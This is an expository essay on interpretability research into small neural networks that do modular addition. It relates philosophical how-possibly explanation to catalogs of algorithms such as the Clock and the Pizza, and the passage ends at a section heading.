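# Catalogs of alternative algorithms for one task as how-possibly explanations of neural networks

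## What a how-possibly explanation is, and what the networks are asked to do

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to use the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out how the network computes its answers. In much of this work, researchers train a tiny network on a task with exact mathematical rules, such as adding hours on a clock face, and then analyze it. For a few of these tasks, they have described several different procedures that all lead to the right answers. A catalog is a list of distinct algorithms that networks use, or could use, for the same task. What such a catalog explains is less obvious than it seems.

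One pair of entries comes from *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained two networks to add modulo 59. Each network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 58 and must return their sum, minus 59 if the sum is 59 or more. Both add correctly, but the researchers interpret them as using different algorithms. One, the Clock, treats each number as an angle and adds the angles, the way an hour hand moves forward. The other, the Pizza, averages two points on a circle and finds the answer from the midpoint's position. The two networks also have different architectures, so chance in training is not the only possible cause of the difference.

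Suppose somebody trains a third network to add modulo 59, and nobody has looked inside it. The two descriptions show that a network can do the task in at least two ways, but they don't show which of the two the third network uses, or whether it uses either. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) drew a similar lesson from a family of related tasks. On their analysis, the general method recurred across networks but the particular pieces varied, so studying one network is not enough to understand the rest.

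Philosophers use the term "how-possibly explanation" for an account of how something could come about or work, whether or not it does so that way in the case at hand. The term is older than the networks and originally meant something slightly different.

### The fielder on the ladder

William Dray, a philosopher of history, introduced the term "how-possibly explanation" in 1957 in an attack on Carl Hempel's theory of explanation. Hempel had published "The Function of General Laws in History" in 1942, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel*, and his *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) later set the theory out at length. On this theory, an explanation is an argument in which a sentence E, reporting the event to be explained, follows from particular facts C₁, …, Cₖ and general laws L₁, …, Lᵣ.

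Hempel's example comes from the philosopher John Dewey, who was washing dishes. Dewey took tumblers out of hot suds, stood them upside down on a plate, and saw soap bubbles push out from under the rims, stop, and shrink back inside. The tumblers had trapped cool air, which the hot glass warmed before the glass and air cooled together. The explanation combines these facts with the laws of gases and heat exchange. Given both, what the bubbles did "was to be expected", and for Hempel that is the sense in which we understand why they did it. (He also allowed statistical explanations, whose premises only make the event probable.) Dray described a stricter requirement, that an explanation of this type show that the event had to happen.

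Dray (1957), in *Explaining Why and Explaining How*, replied that historians often answer a different question. His main example is a baseball game on the radio. A long fly ball is about to hit the centre-field fence high up, and the announcer reports that the fielder has caught it. Listeners who know that the fence is twenty feet high cannot see how he could have done so. The spectators saw him climb the ladder of the scorekeeper's platform at the back of centre field.

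The listener is puzzled because his beliefs seem to rule the catch out (fielders do not jump twenty feet), yet he accepts the announcer's word that it happened. Hearing about the ladder removes the conflict, and he does not also need to know the fielder's motives or a law about fly balls. Dray called this explaining how-possibly, and he called Hempel's kind explaining why-necessarily. He granted that it always makes sense to ask for a why-necessarily explanation after a how-possibly one, but not the reverse. He denied that this makes the how-possibly explanation only part of a fuller one, because he thought that someone who goes on to ask for sufficient conditions for the catch is asking a different question.

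Hempel was not persuaded. He thought people ask "how could that possibly have happened?" only because of what they happen to believe, so he assigned the question to the pragmatics of explanation, which deals with satisfying particular people, rather than the logic. In his example, a friend reports that a teaspoon melted in a cup of hot punch at a New Year's Eve party. The listener objects that metal does not melt at such temperatures, and is told that some metals do, such as Wood's alloy. This answer may end the puzzlement, but a full law-based explanation would require establishing that this particular spoon was made of Wood's alloy.

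Hempel is surely right that the puzzlement depends on the listener, but it is a fact about metals that Wood's alloy melts in hot punch. His example also separates two pieces of information that matter for neural networks. Knowing about Wood's alloy tells us how a spoon could melt in punch, but only a test of the spoon shows that this one melted for that reason. Similarly, a catalog of algorithms describes how a network could perform a task. A claim about what goes on inside a particular network requires a test of that network.

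Dray's own case differs on this point. His fielder did climb the ladder, so his how-possibly explanation was also true of the catch it explained. Pearson (2018), in *How-Possibly Explanation in Biology*, recounts how some philosophers of biology later loosened the term to include explanations that still lack evidence or explanatory factors, and how the dispute over whether such explanations are complete has continued.

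### Possible and actual mechanisms

The sense of "how-possibly explanation" that fits the catalogs comes from philosophers who think that explaining something means describing its mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition of a mechanism as a set of parts that produce or underlie a phenomenon through what they do and how they fit together. In a network trained to add, the phenomenon is the addition, and the parts are groups of numbers in the network's memory.

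A model can match a system's behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about the mechanism. In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver gives the example of two sticks marked with logarithmic scales. Sliding one along the other adds two lengths, and because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the total length marks the product. The sticks model the results of people's multiplication well, but most people do not multiply that way.

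Craver grades models by how far they get beyond such matching. A how-possibly model is a loosely constrained conjecture about the mechanism. It describes parts and activities that would produce the phenomenon if they existed and were arranged as described, but its author may have no idea whether they exist. A how-actually model describes the parts, activities and organization that in fact produce the phenomenon. How-plausibly models fall between the two and agree more or less well with what is already known about the system's components. Craver thinks how-possibly models are useful for mapping out a space of possible mechanisms but are not adequate explanations.

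He insists on the difference for a practical reason. Somebody who knows the real mechanism can say how the system would behave if someone changed it, damaged it or put it in unusual conditions, while somebody who can only match its inputs to its outputs mostly cannot. A network that adds modulo 59 has only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible pairs of inputs, and anyone can write down the correct answer to each. Two networks that agree on all 3,481 may still behave quite differently when a researcher deletes the same fraction of their weights.

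Craver's how-actually model differs from Dray's why-necessarily explanation, though the two are easily confused. Dray distinguishes explanations that show an event could happen from those that show it had to happen. Craver's distinction is about whether a description of a mechanism is true of the system in question. A correct account of how one network adds may therefore not explain why training produced that mechanism rather than another.

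### The networks

The simplest networks in this literature take in two symbols, a and b, and return a third. For every symbol the network stores a vector, that is, a list of numbers, which is the symbol's embedding. The two embeddings feed a hidden layer of units, or neurons. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, its preactivation, and then applies a nonlinear function to the result. In most of the networks at issue that function is ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values as they are. A last set of weights turns the hidden layer's values into one score for each possible answer. These scores are the logits, and the answer with the highest logit is the network's output. Write E_a and E_b for the embeddings. Then neuron i computes

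hᵢ = ReLU(uᵢ · E_a + vᵢ · E_b),

where uᵢ and vᵢ are its weights, and the logit of answer c is the sum of w_ci hᵢ over all neurons i. A part of a network that carries out one identifiable computation goes by the name of circuit.

The network cannot add modulo 59 without its nonlinear step, the ReLU. Without it, the logit of c would be one number that depends on a plus another that depends on b. If we sum the logits of the correct answers over all 3,481 pairs, and then sum the logits of the answers that are too high by one, the two totals are equal, because each sum includes every combination of a with c and every combination of b with c exactly once. In a network that always answered correctly, the first total would have to be larger.

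Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, also have a component called attention. It gives each position in the input a weighted mixture of the vectors at the available positions, with weights computed from the inputs. Attention can therefore directly multiply two quantities that both depend on the inputs, which a layer of weighted sums and ReLUs can only approximate. Of the two networks that add modulo 59, the one that Zhong and colleagues interpret as a Clock is a standard one-layer transformer. The one they interpret as a Pizza has constant attention, so every weight in the mixture equals one regardless of the inputs. The mixing then just adds the two embeddings, and one can treat the whole network as an ordinary ReLU network without attention.

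Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step until the network answers the training examples correctly. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights. Two runs that differ only in the seed produce different networks, which may reach the same accuracy with quite different weights. Researchers train the network on some of the input pairs and test it on the rest.

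Chughtai and colleagues trained networks from 50 seeds on one such task. The networks soon learned the training pairs but failed on the withheld ones. Much later, and rather suddenly, they got the withheld pairs right too. Researchers call this late generalization grokking.

### The tasks

Addition modulo 59 is one case of a general task in which a network is given two elements of a group, a and b, and must output their combination. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements to give an element of the set. The rule must be associative, one element (the identity) must leave every other unchanged, and each element must have an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. The numbers from 0 to 58 form a group under addition modulo 59, with 0 as the identity and 59 − a as the inverse of any a other than 0. This group is cyclic, meaning that repeatedly adding 1 reaches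 every element and returns to the start.

A less familiar group, called S5, consists of the permutations of five objects, which are the ways of rearranging them. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 permutations, and two are combined by doing one after the other. This gives 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible input pairs for a network learning the group. Unlike in addition, the order matters. For example, swapping the first two places of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, while doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB. Chughtai and colleagues chose S5 for their main experiment because permutation groups are in a sense the most general finite groups, since every finite group is contained in one of them.

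A subgroup is a part of a group that is closed under the group's operation and is therefore itself a group. In addition modulo 6, {0, 3} is a subgroup because 3 + 3 = 0. Adding 1 to both members gives {1, 4}, and adding 2 gives {2, 5}. The three sets {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5} are the cosets of the subgroup. They are the same size, and each of the six numbers is in exactly one of them.

Cosets are useful for building algorithms because one can calculate with them. Modulo 6, a number from {1, 4} plus a number from {2, 5} is always in {0, 3}. A device can therefore compute the coset of a + b from the cosets of a and b, which narrows the possible answers from six to two. It can then choose between those two by doing the same with the cosets of {0, 2, 4}, which are the even and the odd numbers. This does not work modulo 59, at least not exactly, because 59 is prime and the only subgroups are {0}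 and the whole group, neither of which divides the numbers usefully.

S5 has many subgroups, one of which consists of the 24 permutations that leave the fifth object in its place. The cosets of this subgroup divide S5 into five blocks of 24. Because the order in which permutations are combined matters, there are two kinds of coset, left and right. One kind groups permutations by the place to which they send the fifth object, and the other groups them by the object they bring to the fifth place.

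The other mathematical tool is the representation, which assigns each group element g a square matrix ρ(g) so that ρ(a)ρ(b) is the matrix of a combined with b. The simplest example assigns each number a modulo p the rotation of a circle through the angle 2πka/p, where k is a fixed whole number. Performing one rotation after another adds their angles, so combining rotations adds the numbers modulo p. The number k is called the frequency, and it is the number of times the rotation goes round the circle as a goes from 0 up to p. The entries of the rotation matrix are cos(2πka/p) and ±sin(2πka/p), so a network whose embedding places a at the point (cos(2πka/p), sin(2πka/p)) has, in effect, written a as a rotation. For p = 59 there are 29 essentially different frequencies, because k and 59 − k describe the same circle in opposite directions.

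A representation is irreducible if it cannot be broken up into smaller ones, the way a large matrix made of separate blocks along its diagonal can. The rotations of the circle are irreducible because no line through the centre stays in place under all of them, so the plane does not split into two independent one-dimensional pieces. S5 has seven irreducible representations. The trivial one assigns 1 to every permutation. The sign representation assigns 1 to permutations made from an even number of swaps and −1 to all others. The remaining five use matrices with four to six rows.

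Representations also provide a way to score answers. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. For a rotation through the angle θ, the trace is 2cos θ, which is largest when θ is zero. To test whether c is the sum of a and b, one can therefore rotate forward by a and by b, rotate back by c, and take the trace of the combined rotation. The result is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). If k and p have no common factor, this is largest only when c is the right answer.

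### Four grades of possibility

When applied to networks and their tasks, the word "possibly" covers several claims of different strength. The four grades below are this report's own and come from neither Dray nor Craver. A crude procedure, looking the answer up in a table with one entry for each of the 3,481 pairs, shows how the grades differ.

The weakest claim is that a procedure gives the right answer for every input, no matter what carries it out. The table and counting forward from a in b single steps both satisfy this claim.

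A more demanding claim is that the architecture can express the procedure, meaning that some choice of weights would make a network of the given size and shape carry it out. This is easy for the table if the network is large enough. Each pair of inputs gets its own neuron, which receives +½ if the first input matches the pair and −½ otherwise, and likewise for the second input. The neuron's preactivation is then 1 for its own pair and 0 or −1 for every other, so exactly one neuron in the layer is active after the ReLU, and a single weight connects it to the right logit. This wiring needs 3,481 neurons, so it does not fit in a hidden layer of 500. Counting in single steps is even harder to express, because a network with one hidden layer has no loop in which to count.

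A procedure may be expressible but not reachable by training, because nothing drives the weights towards it. For example, training can fill in the table's entries for the training pairs, but it provides no information about the entries for the withheld pairs. A network that answers the withheld pairs correctly must therefore be doing something other than looking up pairs it has seen. Reachability also depends on the data, the training method and the size of the network. It comes in degrees, since a procedure counts as reachable whether it turns up for half of all seeds or for one in a million.

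An entry gets the strongest grade when researchers have observed the procedure in a trained network. This shows that the architecture can express the procedure and that training can reach it. The procedure need not be correct on paper, since a trained network may use a method that fails on a few inputs. But the observation depends on an analysis, which can be mistaken. If a later study explains the same network better, the entry drops to whichever weaker grade it still has support for.

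None of the four grades amounts to attribution, the claim that a given catalog entry is the mechanism of one particular trained network. If the Clock and the Pizza correctly describe the networks in which Zhong and colleagues found them, both have the highest grade. But the third network, whose internals nobody has examined, may run either one, both at once, or an algorithm not yet in the catalog. Its correct answers alone are no evidence for the Clock over the Pizza, and knowing whether it has constant attention can only shift the odds between them.

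## Modular addition: the Clock, the Pizza and the runs that fit neither

The first entry in the catalog for modular addition came out of research on grokking. Tom Lieberum set up a small transformer that grokked addition and noticed that the values inside it rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs changed. Neel Nanda then worked back from the network's weights to the algorithm behind the waves. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) called this algorithm Fourier multiplication in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Later that year, Zhong and colleagues renamed it the Clock, added a second algorithm, the Pizza, and reported many networks that fit neither description.

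### The Clock

Nanda's main network adds two numbers modulo 113. It is a one-layer transformer with embeddings of 128 numbers, 512 hidden neurons and four attention heads, which are attention mechanisms that run in parallel. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with weight decay, which constantly pulls all the weights towards zero. The network grokked after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

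Write w for 2πk/p, so that the embedding places a at the point (cos wa, sin wa), and b likewise. The network then computes the point whose angle is the sum of the two angles, using the addition formulas of school trigonometry:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

Finally it compares this point with the position of each possible answer c. The logit of c is

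cos w(a + b) · cos wc + sin w(a + b) · sin wc = cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is largest when c is the right answer.

On a clock face, p is 12 and k is 1, so each hour takes up 30°. To add 8 and 6, the Clock adds their angles, 240° and 180°. The sum is 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2. The logit of 2 is cos 0° = 1, while the neighbouring answers 1 and 3 get cos 30° ≈ 0.87.

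The addition formulas are the hard part for a network, because every term in them multiplies a number that depends on a by a number that depends on b. Attention can supply such products. In each of the four heads, Nanda and colleagues found that the weight on a was close to

0.5 + α(cos wa − cos wb) + β(sin wa − sin wb)

for a single frequency. In two heads, this weight multiplied vectors that carried mostly the same frequency, which produces the products that the formulas need. The other two heads seemed only to make the embeddings larger.

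This account has a gap. The two multiplying heads work at frequencies 35 and 52, but the network uses five frequencies. The products for the other three presumably come from the ReLU layer, and Nanda and colleagues did not show how ReLUs produce them. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, later offered an answer as part of their argument that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one algorithm. (Neurons that square their input would supply products directly, and Andrey Gromov constructed a solution for such neurons on paper.)

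One frequency is enough in exact arithmetic, but some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 against 1 for the correct answer, because 14 × 8 is 112, almost exactly one full turn. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. Adding the two waves puts its score far below the correct answer's, and further waves do the same for other wrong answers. Networks seem to need this margin to learn at all. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) started a network with only one strong frequency in the embedding. Training brought others back, and the network ended with four circles.

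### The evidence for Fourier multiplication

Nanda and colleagues had four kinds of evidence for the algorithm. The most basic was the presence of waves at only a few frequencies. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six were noticeably strong in the embedding, and only five of those (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) mattered later in the network.

They then approximated the weights from the hidden neurons to the logits using ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with an error below 0.55% of the weights' overall size. Along those directions, the hidden layer's values followed cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b), which accounted for 93% to 98% of the variance. For 433 of the 512 hidden neurons, products and sums of waves at a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance.

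A good fit could still describe a by-product of the real computation, so they also removed parts of the network and measured its loss, the error that training reduces. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything else from the logits lowered it by 70%. When they removed the ten directions from the hidden layer's output, the network did worse than if it had given all 113 answers the same probability. These results are the best evidence that the network relies on the waves.

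Knowing the algorithm also let them follow the mechanism during training. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the network's loss stayed flat on both the training pairs and the withheld pairs, but removing the five frequencies harmed its answers on the training pairs more and more. So the network was moving from stored answers to Fourier multiplication while its performance barely changed.

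Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on four more seeds, whose networks each used three or four frequencies that differed from seed to seed. They also trained networks with more data, with two layers, and with other moduli. They concluded that every network that generalized after training with weight decay used "some variation" of the algorithm. The fit varied widely, however. Across 21 of these further networks, a sum of Clock logits explained between 63.9% and 99.0% of the variance in the actual logits.

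### The Pizza

In a 2023 NeurIPS paper, Zhong and colleagues asked what happens when attention cannot multiply. Their Model A, the Pizza network, has constant attention, and their Model B, the Clock network, has ordinary attention (one sentence in the paper swaps the two). Both models have 128-dimensional embeddings and were trained on 80% of the input pairs.

Model A's ReLU layer receives only the sum of the two embeddings. The embeddings nevertheless form circles, as they do in Model B. Half the sum is the midpoint between the two points on the circle, and trigonometry gives its position:

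(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint therefore points in the direction of half the summed angle, or the opposite way if cos(w(a − b)/2) is negative. Its distance from the centre is the absolute value of that cosine, which depends on how far apart the two inputs are.

On the clock face, 8 lies at 240° and 6 lies at 180°. Their midpoint is (−0.75, −0.433), which is 0.866 from the centre at an angle of 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, which is equivalent to 60°, so the answer is 2.

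The doubling is necessary because pairs with the same sum can have midpoints on opposite sides of the centre. For example, 2 and 0 also add up to 2, and their midpoint is just as far out but lies at 30°, directly opposite 210°. Doubling either angle gives 60°. All the pairs that add up to 2 have midpoints on one line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line. The points nearest to a given line form two opposite slices, which give the Pizza its name.

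With the direction doubled, the logit of c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the Clock's logit multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. In the example, the logit is 0.866 for the answer 2 and 0.75 for its neighbours, so the right answer still has the highest logit, but by a smaller margin than in the Clock.

A ReLU layer can approximately double an angle using only absolute values. Two neurons can compute each absolute value, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Zhong and colleagues use the fact that |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. If the midpoint is (x, y), then |x| − |y| approximates the cosine of the doubled angle, times the midpoint's distance from the centre. The matching approximation for the sine is (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2. For 8 and 6, the cosine and sine terms are 0.317 and 0.612, which give an angle of about 63°. The exact angle is 60°, or 2 o'clock,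 which is still the nearest hour.

The networks do something messier than this. Zhong and colleagues traced the weights of a related network with an extra layer and found that it used 44 hidden units for a single circle. Together, these units approximated a wave at twice the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues checked the doubling in their Pizza networks by running all the inputs and recording the outputs. This confirms that the layer doubles the angle but does not explain how.

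### Opposite points

Unlike the Clock, the Pizza cannot distinguish between pairs of opposite numbers. On a clock face, 1 and 7 lie opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. The factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| is then zero, and every answer gets the same logit. Pairs such as 2 and 8 or 3 and 9 have the same midpoint but different sums, so no later step can recover the sum from the midpoint.

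No two numbers modulo 59 are exactly opposite, because 59 is odd, but some come very close. Model A's three main circles have frequencies 17, 3 and 44. On the first, the numbers 0 and 26 are nearly opposite and the factor is only 0.03, so a little noise can change the answer. On the second and third, the same numbers lie closer together, and the factors are 0.53 and 0.34. The network adds up the logits from all three circles, so the second and third determine the answer for this pair.

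More circles of the same kind would not be enough to identify the sum of 1 and 7 on the clock face, because the two numbers are opposite at every odd frequency and circles with even frequencies cannot separate an answer from the one six hours away. Zhong and colleagues found a different solution in Model A, which they call an accompanying pizza. This is an extra circle with twice the frequency of a main circle. The network compares the inputs' midpoint on the extra circle with the answers' positions on the main circle, with the sign reversed. On the extra circle, 1 and 7 are both at 60°, so their midpoint is too. Reversing the sign turns 60° into 240°, which is the position of the right answer, 8, on the main circle.

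Each of Model A's three main circles has an accompanying one, but these contribute little once training is over. With only the accompanying circles removed, the model still gets 99.7% of the pairs right. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that these circles form early to cover the weak pairs and become unimportant later because of weight decay. In a similar network after 600 passes through the data, removing an accompanying circle lowered accuracy more, from 99.7% to 97.9%.

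### What separates Model A from Model B

In one of several tests of their two descriptions, Zhong and colleagues measured how a logit responds to a small change in each of the two embeddings. In a Pizza, the logit depends only on the sum of the embeddings, so a small change has the same effect whichever embedding it is made to. In a Clock, the logit contains products, so the effect of changing a's embedding depends on b's. Gradient symmetricity measures how closely the two responses agree, averaged over 100 random choices of inputs and answer. It was 99.37% in Model A and 33.36% in Model B.

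Model A's gradient symmetry is weaker evidence for the Pizza than it looks. The architecture adds the two input embeddings first, apart from a side connection that passes on one of them, so almost any algorithm in it would have symmetric gradients. The symmetry counts against the Clock, but the architecture had already nearly ruled it out.

Another test uses only the logit of the correct answer, where a + b − c is zero. The Clock formula then gives the same value for every pair of inputs, while the Pizza formula gives |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. The researchers defined distance irrelevance as how much the correct logits vary among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by how much they vary overall. A value near 0 means that the difference between the inputs accounts for nearly all the variation, as it should in a Pizza. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85.

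"The Clock and the Pizza" also compares the formulas with all of Model A's logits, keeping one circle of the embedding at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance for each of the three circles, and the Clock formula about 75%. The two formulas differ only by a factor between 0 and 1, so they rise and fall together. Even if a network's logits followed the Pizza formula exactly, the Clock formula would still explain about 80% of their variance, so the 75% does not mean that Model A is partly a Clock.

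In Nanda's earlier work, plain waves in a + b explained 93% to 98% of the variance along the ten directions in the main network's hidden layer. In a pure Pizza they would explain at most about 81%. But in one of the two-layer networks the average was 71.9%. That figure gives little support for calling the network a variation of the Clock, though it does not make it a Pizza.

The two models' accuracy also differs when only part of the embedding is kept. With one circle, Model A got 32.8% of all pairs right and failed completely at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. With its six strongest directions, which make three circles, it reached 91.4%. Model B reached 100% with its six strongest directions, and its accuracy did not depend on a − b.

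Model B does not match the Clock formula perfectly, however. With a single circle left, its correct logits varied with a + b, although the formula makes them constant. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the last step, reading off the answer, is imperfect when only one circle remains.

The case for the Pizza in Model A rests mainly on the 99% fit and the predicted failures, but even this evidence does not determine which circuit the network uses. Zhong and colleagues prove that any symmetric weighted sum of two circular embeddings at one frequency contains the factor cos(w(a − b)/2). They therefore define the Pizza by the pattern in its logits rather than by a particular circuit, so two networks with quite different hidden layers can both count as Pizzas.

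### Turning attention up and down

To study models between Model A and Model B, Zhong and colleagues introduced an attention rate α from 0 to 1. They replaced each matrix of attention weights M with αM + (1 − α)J, where every entry of J is 1. Attention is constant at α = 0, as in Model A, and ordinary at α = 1, as in Model B. They trained many one-layer networks at random attention rates, first with a width (embedding length) of 128 and then with widths from 32 to 512.

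Among networks with circular embeddings, low attention rates mostly gave Pizzas and high ones mostly gave Clocks. The boundary between the two was nearly linear in a plot of attention rate against width, and wider networks needed a higher attention rate to produce mostly Clocks. The researchers' explanation is that extra width helps the ordinary layers more than it helps attention, because each attention weight is a single number regardless of vector length.

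The boundary is a tendency, so full attention does not guarantee a Clock. After several tries, the researchers obtained a network of width 1,024 with full attention that met their definition of a Pizza, with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 99.5%. In another network with full attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded. Guesses about a network's final algorithm can therefore be wrong if they are based on its architecture or on an early snapshot.

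Zhong and colleagues suggest that a network near the boundary could run the Clock on some of its circles and the Pizza on others, which would explain why the two measures change gradually between the extremes. They did not analyze the internals of such a network to confirm this.

The researchers also trained networks that have no attention and pass the two embeddings to the hidden layer side by side instead of adding them. These networks had very high distance irrelevance, which is typical of the Clock, although the lack of attention to do the multiplication might suggest the Pizza. Their embeddings were also less often circular. In one network with circular embeddings, the pattern of correct logits resembled the Clock's but did not match it. The two measures can therefore place a network closer to one catalog entry without showing that it uses that algorithm. The researchers left these networks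 for later work.

### The runs without circles

All the results about the boundary come from networks with circular embeddings, which were a minority. Zhong and colleagues plotted only runs that got every withheld pair right. Circular embeddings appeared in 34.31% of the one-layer networks, 9.95% of those with two layers, 11.55% with three and 6.08% with four. Most of the trained networks therefore fit neither the Clock nor the Pizza, although they had learned to add just as well.

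These percentages depend on how one defines a circle. Zhong and colleagues took the four directions in which the embeddings vary most and measured how closely each follows a single wave. A network counted as circular if the average was at least 99.5%. Models A and B both scored around 99.8%, so the cut-off is strict, and a network with slightly noisy circles would fail it. A network with two circles of nearly equal size might also fail, because its strongest directions could mix the two frequencies. Zhong and colleagues report that they still found Pizza-like measurements when they included the networks without circular embeddings. Some of the excluded runs may therefore be imperfect Clocks or Pizzas.

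The shares also depend on the mix of attention rates and widths that the researchers sampled, so they don't measure how often an ordinary transformer would learn a circle.

Still, some of the embeddings look nothing like circles. In one network, the strongest direction arranged the numbers along a line, once they were suitably reordered. In another, the three strongest directions formed a looping curve similar to a Lissajous curve, the path of a point that swings at a different rate in each direction. Zhong and colleagues' table of algorithms lists such shapes in a row for "non-circular" solutions. That row has "N/A" under gradient symmetry and required nonlinearity, where the Clock and the Pizza have entries. Researchers have observed that trained networks can add with these embeddings, but they have no procedure to put in the catalog.

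One can easily devise a procedure for the line that works on paper, such as placing each number a at distance a along the line and adding the two distances. Modulo 59, the total lies between 0 and 116, and each answer c corresponds to the totals c and c + 59 (except 58, which has only one). A hidden layer would then have to distinguish 117 positions. Zhong and colleagues left open whether the network with the line-like embedding does anything like this, along with the rest of the non-circular cases.

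Later accounts of the field often leave these runs out. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular structure "a robust empirical regularity" across studies of modular addition and cites Zhong and colleagues among them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, describes "the learned algorithm" of grokked networks as trigonometric identities and cites Nanda and colleagues. Both summaries fit the networks that researchers have analyzed in most detail much better than they fit the 34.31%.

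Muşat (2024), in *Clustering and Alignment*, looked more closely at embeddings that do not form circles. He trained small networks with constant attention to add modulo 17, and gave each number a two-dimensional embedding so that he could plot it directly. Besides circles, the embeddings tended to form grids with regular steps between the numbers. In a good grid, pairs with the same sum land close together after the network adds their embeddings, so the later layers only have to recognize the clusters.

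Muşat trained 100 networks at each of four weight decay settings, and between 82 and 100 per setting did not form circles. But the average accuracy of these networks on the withheld pairs was only between 18.2% and 51.6%, and networks with more flaws in their grids did worse. Zhong and colleagues' non-circular networks got all their withheld pairs right and had much more room in their embeddings. Most of them therefore probably don't use the flawed grids that Muşat found, though some might use a cleaner version.

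## Whether the Clock and the Pizza are two mechanisms or one

The universality hypothesis holds that neural networks trained on the same task, or on related ones, arrive at similar internal solutions. If it is true, researchers can learn a good deal about other such networks by analyzing one. The Clock and the Pizza looked like a counterexample, but McCracken and colleagues argue that they are versions of a single abstract algorithm. In a later paper, largely the same researchers go further and argue that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not occur in trained networks at all.

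### Remainders and near-remainders

The abstract algorithm takes its name from the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The modulus 91 is 7 × 13, and because 7 and 13 have no common factor, the theorem guarantees that each number from 0 to 90 has its own pair of remainders when divided by 7 and by 13. One can therefore add modulo 91 by doing two smaller additions, one modulo 7 and one modulo 13.

To add 50 and 51 modulo 91, we can start with their remainders. They leave remainders 1 and 2 when divided by 7, so their sum leaves remainder 3 and lies in the coset {3, 10, 17, 24, …}. They leave remainders 11 and 12 when divided by 13, which add up to 23, or 10 modulo 13, so the sum also lies in {10, 23, 36, 49, …}. The only number below 91 in both cosets is 10, which is the right answer.

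A wave can pick out a coset if its frequency shares a factor with the modulus. Modulo 66, the wave cos(2π · 11a/66) repeats every six numbers, so it has the same value at 0, 6, 12 and so on up to 60. This fails modulo 67, because 67 is prime, but the wave cos(2π · 11a/67) still nearly repeats every six numbers. It is 1 at 0, 0.996 at 6 and 0.982 at 12, and keeps falling slowly with each further step of six. McCracken and colleagues call such a run of numbers, reached from a centre by steps of one fixed size, an approximate coset. The step size depends on the frequency. For frequency 17 in Zhong and colleagues' Model A, where the modulus is 59, the step size is 7, because 17 × 7 is 119, one more than twice 59.

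The neurons that work with these runs have a standard form, which the researchers call a simple neuron. With w = 2πk/n for frequency k, its preactivation is

cos(w(a − s)) + cos(w(b − t)),

and its weight to the logit of c is proportional to cos(w(c − s − t)). The neuron responds most when a is close to s and b is close to t, counting closeness in steps, and it then favours answers close to s + t. Other neurons with the same frequency have other values of s and t. Together they produce logits that peak at a + b and are nearly as high at its neighbours. Adding the logits from several frequencies leaves only the right answer with a high score everywhere, much as intersecting cosets does in the exact theorem.

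### Why a few frequencies are enough

A randomly chosen frequency has a fair chance of clearly separating a given wrong answer from the right one. The chance that m random frequencies all fail shrinks exponentially as m grows. There are n − 1 wrong answers, so m only has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of n.

McCracken and colleagues put numbers on this. If every frequency contributes a wave of height 1, the right answer scores m. With probability at least ρ, it leads every wrong answer by more than δm provided that

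m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For ρ = ½ and δ ≈ 0.156, this reduces to m > ln n. For n = 113, that means more than 4.7 frequencies, and Nanda and colleagues' main network used five.

The derivation is a heuristic that assumes random frequencies of equal strength and approximates the cosine in a way the paper acknowledges is poor away from the peak. The paper therefore also reports counts of the frequencies in trained networks, with moduli up to 4,013 for transformers and 4,999 for networks without attention. Logarithmic curves fitted the counts closely for both of Zhong and colleagues' architectures.

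The analogy with the exact theorem is looser than the shared logarithm suggests. A number n has at most log₂ n prime factors, so the exact method also needs few sub-problems. But if n is prime, it has only one prime factor, and the exact method offers no shortcut. Trained networks need about as many waves for a prime as for nearby numbers, because the number of waves depends on how large a margin the network needs and little on the factors of n.

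Networks with a single hidden layer and no learned embedding are an exception to the logarithmic scaling, since they use about n/2 frequencies. Adding either an embedding or a second hidden layer reduces this to a handful, and the researchers say they do not know why.

### One search algorithm in two programs

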